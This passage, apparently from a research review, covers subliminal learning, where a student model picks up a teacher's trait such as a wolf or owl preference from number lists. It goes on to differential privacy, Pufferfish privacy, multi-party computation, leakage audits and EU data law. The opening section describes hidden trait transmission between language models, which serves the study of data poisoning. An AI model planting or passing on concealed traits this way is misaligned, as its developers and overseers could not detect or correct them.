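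The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. When the researchers applied the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, they recovered most of the effect for the animals they tested this way.

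Nief and colleagues also describe two explanations by other researchers. Zur and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of one token, such as "owl", unavoidably raises the probability of certain unrelated ones, such as "087". Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few tokens that the teacher would not have produced without the trait. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

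The evidence does not show that the whole effect is a LoRA artifact. The theorem applies to ordinary training, and OpenAI does not reveal how it fine-tunes the models that showed the strongest effects. But the new results weaken the practical warning, because a trait that appears only at certain ranks and with a matching prompt is much less likely to spread by accident than the first paper suggested.

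### Does the remaining data explain the difference?

One explanation for these mixed results is that filtering works for detailed facts that the remaining data does not imply, and fails for anything that data still encodes. Part of this must be true. If a developer trains a model from scratch, everything it learns comes from the remaining data, apart from random choices made during training. Using mutual information *I* as before,

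*I*(fact, model) ≤ *I*(fact, remaining data)

If the remaining data carries no information about a fact, no model trained on it can do better than guess. Even when the data does carry that information, a model may fail to extract it. For example, the distances to City 50337 determined the answer, but the model still got it wrong 44% of the time.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much their remaining documents implied about biological threats. A score at chance shows that their models could not work out the answers, but a more capable model might do so from the same documents. The evidence on scale is mixed. In the medical and protein studies, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the larger model was better at inferring unstated facts. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering might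 eventually reverse as models become able to learn from the few examples a filter misses.

The studies also differ in what the models had already learned, which could explain the results. The filtered models had to learn a subject from scratch. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it with a code, while the student models in the owl experiment had already learned about owls and only had to develop a stronger preference for them. Learning something new may be harder for a model than connecting or reweighting what it has already learned.

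O'Brien and colleagues propose a different distinction, between knowledge and propensities. Two other groups had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. A propensity such as rudeness requires no precise facts, so a model could pick it up from many sources. This would explain the owls as well as the toxic text, but not City 50337, which is a matter of fact.

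In subliminal learning, whether data still carries a trait also depends on which model trains on it. One model picked up a preference for owls from a list of numbers, but another model trained on the same list learned nothing about owls. A developer therefore can't tell whether filtered data still carries a trait by inspecting the data alone.

The protein study comes closest to a direct test. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, predictions worsened mostly for those families, so the remaining viruses did little to make up for the missing ones. But when they fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, its predictions for viral proteins improved. This closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of measurements and 33% on another. The permitted data evidently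 contained some of what the filter was meant to remove, or helped the model use what it had already learned. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

A stronger test would train models from scratch on data that leaves out a particular fact, add hints about that fact in measured amounts, and find how many hints it takes before the models can state it. None of these studies did that.

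## What protects sensitive information when removal does not?

A developer who can't tell what sensitive information the remaining data reveals can instead limit how much a published result depends on any one person, or keep the result away from people who might misuse it. These protections offer different guarantees, and none stops every attacker described so far.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies to any procedure *M* that turns a dataset into a result, such as a statistic or a trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *T* of possible results,

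Pr[*M*(*D*) in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *T*]

A common looser version adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side. To satisfy either version, *M* usually has to add random noise.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. An attacker knows the HIV status of every patient but one, knows that 40 of them have HIV, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the last patient does too. The exact count would reveal that patient's status. The hospital therefore adds Laplace noise to the count before publishing it. This noise is a random number whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. Since the true count is 40 or 41, any published figure is at most e^ε times as probable under one count as under the other.

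With ε = 0.5, that factor is 1.65, so the attacker's odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 1.65:1, a probability of 62%. The published count is off by 2 on average. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) also interprets ε as a cap on how far an attacker's odds can shift, for a more general family of guarantees.

The cap loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the value Lukas and colleagues used, the factor is 2,981, so the guarantee would let an attacker go from 50% to 99.97% certainty. Their attacks on that model recovered only 1% of masked names. The real leak can therefore be far smaller than the cap, but at ε = 8 the evidence for that comes from the attacks, not the guarantee.

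Unlike censoring, differential privacy doesn't require a list of sensitive attributes, because it covers everything in a person's record. Its guarantee also holds whatever attack model or auxiliary data the attacker has. But it limits only what the result reveals through that person's own record. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) gives the example of a differentially private study showing that smokers are more likely to have lung disease. Anyone who knows that a patient smokes can then infer a higher risk, but the study would have shown the same thing without that patient. For the same reason, differential privacy did not weaken the white-box attack Jayaraman and Evans used to pick out Hispanic patients.

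Differential privacy doesn't hide the make-up of a dataset either. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether women make up 33% or 67% of 2,000 records. The two possibilities differ in 680 records, and the exponent in the guarantee is ε multiplied by the number of records that differ. Even with ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of e^68, or more than 10²⁹, so it gives no meaningful protection against this inference.

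### Adding noise to each person's data

Training with differential privacy protects the people in the training set, but not someone who later submits a new photograph to the finished model. For that person, a developer can use local differential privacy, in which the person's own device adds noise before it sends anything. Stadler and colleagues define it for an encoder *E*. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any representation *z*,

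Pr[*E*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ 2^ε × Pr[*E*(*x*′) = *z*]

They use 2 in place of the usual e so that ε is in bits, like their measure of leakage.

They prove that any encoder that meets this condition also satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. The formula for maximal leakage given earlier shows why. Choose any input *x*₀. No other input can make a representation more than 2^ε times as probable as *x*₀ does, so

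Σ_z max_x Pr[*z* | *x*] ≤ 2^ε × Σ_z Pr[*z* | *x*₀] = 2^ε

because the probabilities for *x*₀ add up to 1. Maximal leakage is therefore at most ε bits. Knowing the task label can't raise this limit, since a label can only rule inputs out.

Earlier researchers found that differential privacy reduced accuracy too much and hoped that least-privilege learning would reduce it less. Stadler and colleagues conclude that it can't, because their theorem gives the same upper limit on usefulness for both guarantees when the task label is never certain.

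Two methods with the same ceiling can reduce task accuracy by different amounts, so this conclusion is too strong. In the earlier example with photographs A and B, an encoder that reports which photograph it received leaks one bit and allows 90% task accuracy. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 allows the encoder to name the right photograph only two times in three, which reduces task accuracy to 63%. Least privilege preserves more accuracy at the same setting because its guarantee is weaker. It allows the recipient to learn for certain which photograph the person sent, while local differential privacy always leaves some doubt.

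Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that their leakage measure is weaker because it averages over the population instead of considering the worst case. Their theorem still rules out the representation developers had hoped for, which would be very useful for such a task and reveal almost nothing else.

### Hiding the make-up of a dataset

An organisation that wants to hide the make-up of its data needs a guarantee about the make-up itself. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings built one from Pufferfish privacy, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2014. Where differential privacy compares two datasets, Pufferfish compares two possible secrets, *a* and *b*. For example, *a* might be "a third of our customers are women" and *b* "two thirds are". The guarantee is

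Pr[*M*(*X*) in *T* | *a*, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*) in *T* | *b*, θ] + δ

Here *X* is the dataset, and θ is an assumption about how the data arises, including how the secret relates to the other columns. The inequality has to hold for every θ that the data holder considers possible.

In one of their examples, a school wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their average family income. It first calculates Δ, the largest difference in expected average weight between any two income levels that it wants to keep indistinguishable. It then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance

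σ² = 2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ) × (Δ ÷ ε)² − *V*

where *V* is how much the average weight would vary by chance among schools with the same average income. If the result is zero or negative, the school adds no noise. So if weight and income are unrelated, it can publish the exact average.

When average weight and average income are related, hiding average income can require a lot of noise. Suppose Δ is 1 kg and the school has 1,000 students, whose weights have a standard deviation of 10 kg. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 kg, which makes the published average useless. Differential privacy for individual students would need much less noise. If weights range from 40 to 120 kg, one student can change the average by at most 0.08 kg, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 kg is enough. With ten times as many students, that standard deviation would fall to 0.08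 kg. The noise needed to hide average income would stay at 9.7 kg, because adding students doesn't weaken the link between average weight and average income.

The amount of noise needed also depends on what the data holder is willing to assume. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings give an example with four people and two yes-or-no attributes, in which the data holder publishes how many people have the first attribute and hides how many have the second. This example uses a different mechanism, which adds Laplace noise. The table shows how the average size of the noise depends on the assumed probability of having the first attribute, which may differ between people with and without the second.

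| Assumed probability of the first attribute | Average size of the noise |
|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1/ε |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 2/ε |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 4/ε |

With ε = 1, the last row gives an average error of 4 in a count that can't exceed 4. The first row is much better, but its guarantee fails if the attributes are more strongly linked than the data holder assumed.

The data holder also has to name the secret in advance, as a developer does in censoring. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes this as a requirement of the whole framework, and *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) adds that the quantity to protect will differ from case to case. These mechanisms are easiest to use for simple statistics. To protect a neural network this way, its developer would need to calculate how the secret affects the network's parameters or predictions, which is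 much harder than calculating its effect on an average.

### What encryption protects

The two banks in the earlier money-laundering example used secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to imitate a trusted outsider who collects all the data, computes the agreed result and returns only that. Each party learns only the result and what it can infer from the result and its own data.

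That exception can be large. If two companies use this method to compute their average wage bill, each can double the average and subtract its own wage bill to find the other's. A trained model is much more detailed than an average. The curious bank needed only the model's predictions, so keeping the model encrypted would not have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the last party to join is the most exposed. The others can compare the model's predictions from before and after it joined.

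Encryption is more useful for the running example of a face sent to a gender classifier. If the phone encrypts the photograph and the server runs the whole classifier on the encrypted data, the server never holds a readable representation for an attacker to analyse. The main drawback is slower computation.

A group of hospitals could train a model with differential privacy inside a multi-party computation. The multi-party computation would hide each hospital's records from the others, and the noise added for differential privacy would limit what the finished model reveals about any one patient. The overall make-up of each hospital's data could still leak.

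### Sharing less

A simpler protection is to send the server only the prediction. If the phone runs the whole gender classifier and sends one of two words, the server can at most double its chance of guessing any other fact about the person. In the FaceScrub test, the representation revealed far more about identity than that.

The phone should send only the word, not the exact probability behind it, because a number with many digits can carry more information. Predictions about the same person can also identify them when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers have over a million possible combinations, enough to single out one person in a large city. Even a single answer reveals whatever the task label implies. Stadler and colleagues consider it infeasible for a provider to list every attribute a prediction might reveal, but suggest that providers could test the most sensitive ones and tell users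 the results.

Hospitals that share representations can't send predictions instead, because the recipients want to train their own models. They can restrict access, but how much this helps depends on the attacker. Song and Shmatikov assume an attacker who can run the encoder on labelled examples, so keeping the encoder private could hinder that attack. It would not stop the attacker He and colleagues describe, who trains on the released representations and needs to know the attribute for only some of the patients. To stop that attacker, a hospital could keep the representations on its own computers, run the recipients' training code there, and release only the finished models, though these may also leak sensitive information.

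A hospital can also make recipients sign an agreement not to infer attributes or identify patients. This gives the hospital grounds for legal action but does not make the inference harder. Someone who breaks the agreement on a private computer may leave no trace. An agreement therefore works best with known recipients who have a reputation to lose, and it offers no protection against theft.

### How to audit a release

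Sensitive information can still leak under all of these protections, so a data holder should measure the leakage before releasing anything. The failed and misleading tests in earlier sections suggest how to do this. Suppose a hospital plans to release chest X-ray representations for diagnosing collapsed lungs and wants to know what they reveal about its patients.

The hospital should first write down who the attacker is, what they have and what they want. A partner hospital with treatment records for its own patients is a different threat from someone who steals a single file. He and colleagues recommend giving the test attacker each patient's true diagnosis, even if the hospital doesn't plan to release it. This gives the attacker at least as much information as any release would, so the test will not underestimate leakage because the attacker had too little information.

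The hospital then trains a new attack on the finished representations, because the adversary used during censoring is no substitute, as Elazar and Goldberg found. The new attack should be at least as powerful as any network used in the defence, and the hospital should try several kinds. Stadler and colleagues, for example, chose a random forest, which combines many decision trees, because it did better than the other classifiers they tried. The hospital must test the attack on patients who are not in its training set, since two images of one patient may look alike for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

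The attack also needs two checks. It should be able to find the attribute in the unprotected representations, if it is there, and it should do at least as well as predicting the diagnosis from the representation and guessing the attribute from the diagnosis. Some of the attacks described earlier, including Samuelson's, failed the second check, so their low scores are weak evidence of safety.

The hospital should also test attributes it did not try to remove, because hiding one can expose another. These should include attributes that did not vary in the training data, since Song and Shmatikov's classifiers still leaked race when trained on people of only one race. No one can test for an attribute that nobody has recorded, but the hospital can test whether an attacker can match two representations of the same patient. An attacker who can match them may be able to learn many other things about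 the patient from other records.

To interpret the results, the hospital should compare them with those of a second attacker who lacks the representations and imputes the sensitive attribute from the same auxiliary data, the diagnosis and any other facts a real attacker would know.

The hospital should then repeat the comparison among patients with the same diagnosis, because an overall score can hide a leak, as it did in the X-ray audit. He and colleagues average the AUROC of the diagnosis groups, giving each group a weight equal to the number of pairs it contains:

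weight = patients with the attribute × patients without it

Even this average can hide a serious leak. Suppose one group has 500 patients with the attribute and 500 without, and the attack's AUROC is 0.55. Another group has 20 with it and 980 without, and the AUROC is 0.95. The weights are 250,000 and 19,600, so the average is only 0.58, even though the attack is very good at picking out the 20 patients in the second group. He and colleagues therefore advise examining each group's result too.

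The audit should also report how much the protection reduced accuracy at the intended task, because even blank representations would pass every privacy test. The hospital should measure this loss for a simple linear model and a neural network, since LEACE harmed the linear model much more. Passing the audit shows only that these attacks failed. A hospital that keeps control of its representations can repeat the audit as attacks improve and withdraw access if necessary, but it can't recall files that others have already copied.

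### Regulating use instead of learning

Song and Shmatikov want regulators to control how people use models rather than what the models learn. One reason is consent, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often requires before an organisation uses personal data. A company can't ask people to consent to everything a trained model has learned, because nobody can determine what that is. Deleting the training data later doesn't solve this, because someone can still repurpose the model.

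This argument is persuasive even if overlearning is not inevitable, because a developer who could hide any attribute would still have to choose which ones to hide. However, rules on use are hard to enforce once a model is released. A regulator can examine a bank's lending decisions, but not what an anonymous person does with a downloaded model. Regulating use therefore works best when the data holder also restricts access.

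The GDPR already regulates how personal data is used to some extent. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specific, legitimate purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. If a company collected photographs to verify its users' identity and later inferred their race from an encoder's representations of the photographs, it would have to justify the second use separately, even if it had never trained the encoder to recognise race.

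### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a company might try to avoid it by claiming that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises them to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

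The company has to support its claim with evidence, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Deleting a column or scrubbing names should not meet that standard on its own, because neither shows that attacks fail. The results of a thorough audit would be much better evidence.

This test covers only the people whose data trained the model. It does not measure what the model reveals about the make-up of a company's customers, or what a representation reveals about a new user.

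The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could change some of these rules by amending the GDPR, among other laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that their version would make personal data available for AI training. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. This matters here because the EDPB's test depends on that definition.

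The changes were still proposals on 17 November, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described a trade union institute's warning that they would weaken workers' data protection rights. The existing purpose limitation rule therefore still applies.

### Collecting sensitive data to detect bias

A separate reform, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is already law. It changes when organisations may use what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias.

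The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. A city could now rely on it to check whether software that scores permit applications disadvantages an ethnic group. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP.

In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. The final text includes both requirements. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must control and document access to the data, prevent other parties from accessing it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period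 has ended, whichever comes first. The GDPR's rules also continue to apply.

Article 4a gives permission to organisations that the old provision did not cover, but it does not require them to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will be required to, but the same reform postponed the deadlines for many of those systems to 2027 and 2028, so these developers can start checking before they have to (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

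### Why measuring discrimination needs the attribute

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another of the same size. If the lender has deleted ethnicity from its records, it can see only its overall approval rate of 50%. Proxies can still produce the difference between the groups, so deletion may leave the discrimination in place while making it harder to detect.

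The lender could estimate each applicant's ethnicity from surname and postcode, much as Meta does with race in its advertising system. But errors in the estimates would make the gap look smaller. If they are right for 80% of people in each group, whatever the lender's decision, the measured approval rates would be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

The lender would measure a gap of 12 percentage points when the real one is 20.

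Censoring and concept erasure need labels for the attribute too, and so does an audit, to determine whether an attack has succeeded.

Article 4a makes it easier to obtain such labels, but only for work on bias. A company that wants ethnicity labels solely to test whether its representations leak ethnicity would need another legal basis. The conditions may also make repeated or independent checks difficult. A company that deletes the labels after correcting a bias will have to collect them again to see whether the bias has returned, and the ban on access by other parties could prevent it from sharing them with an outside auditor.
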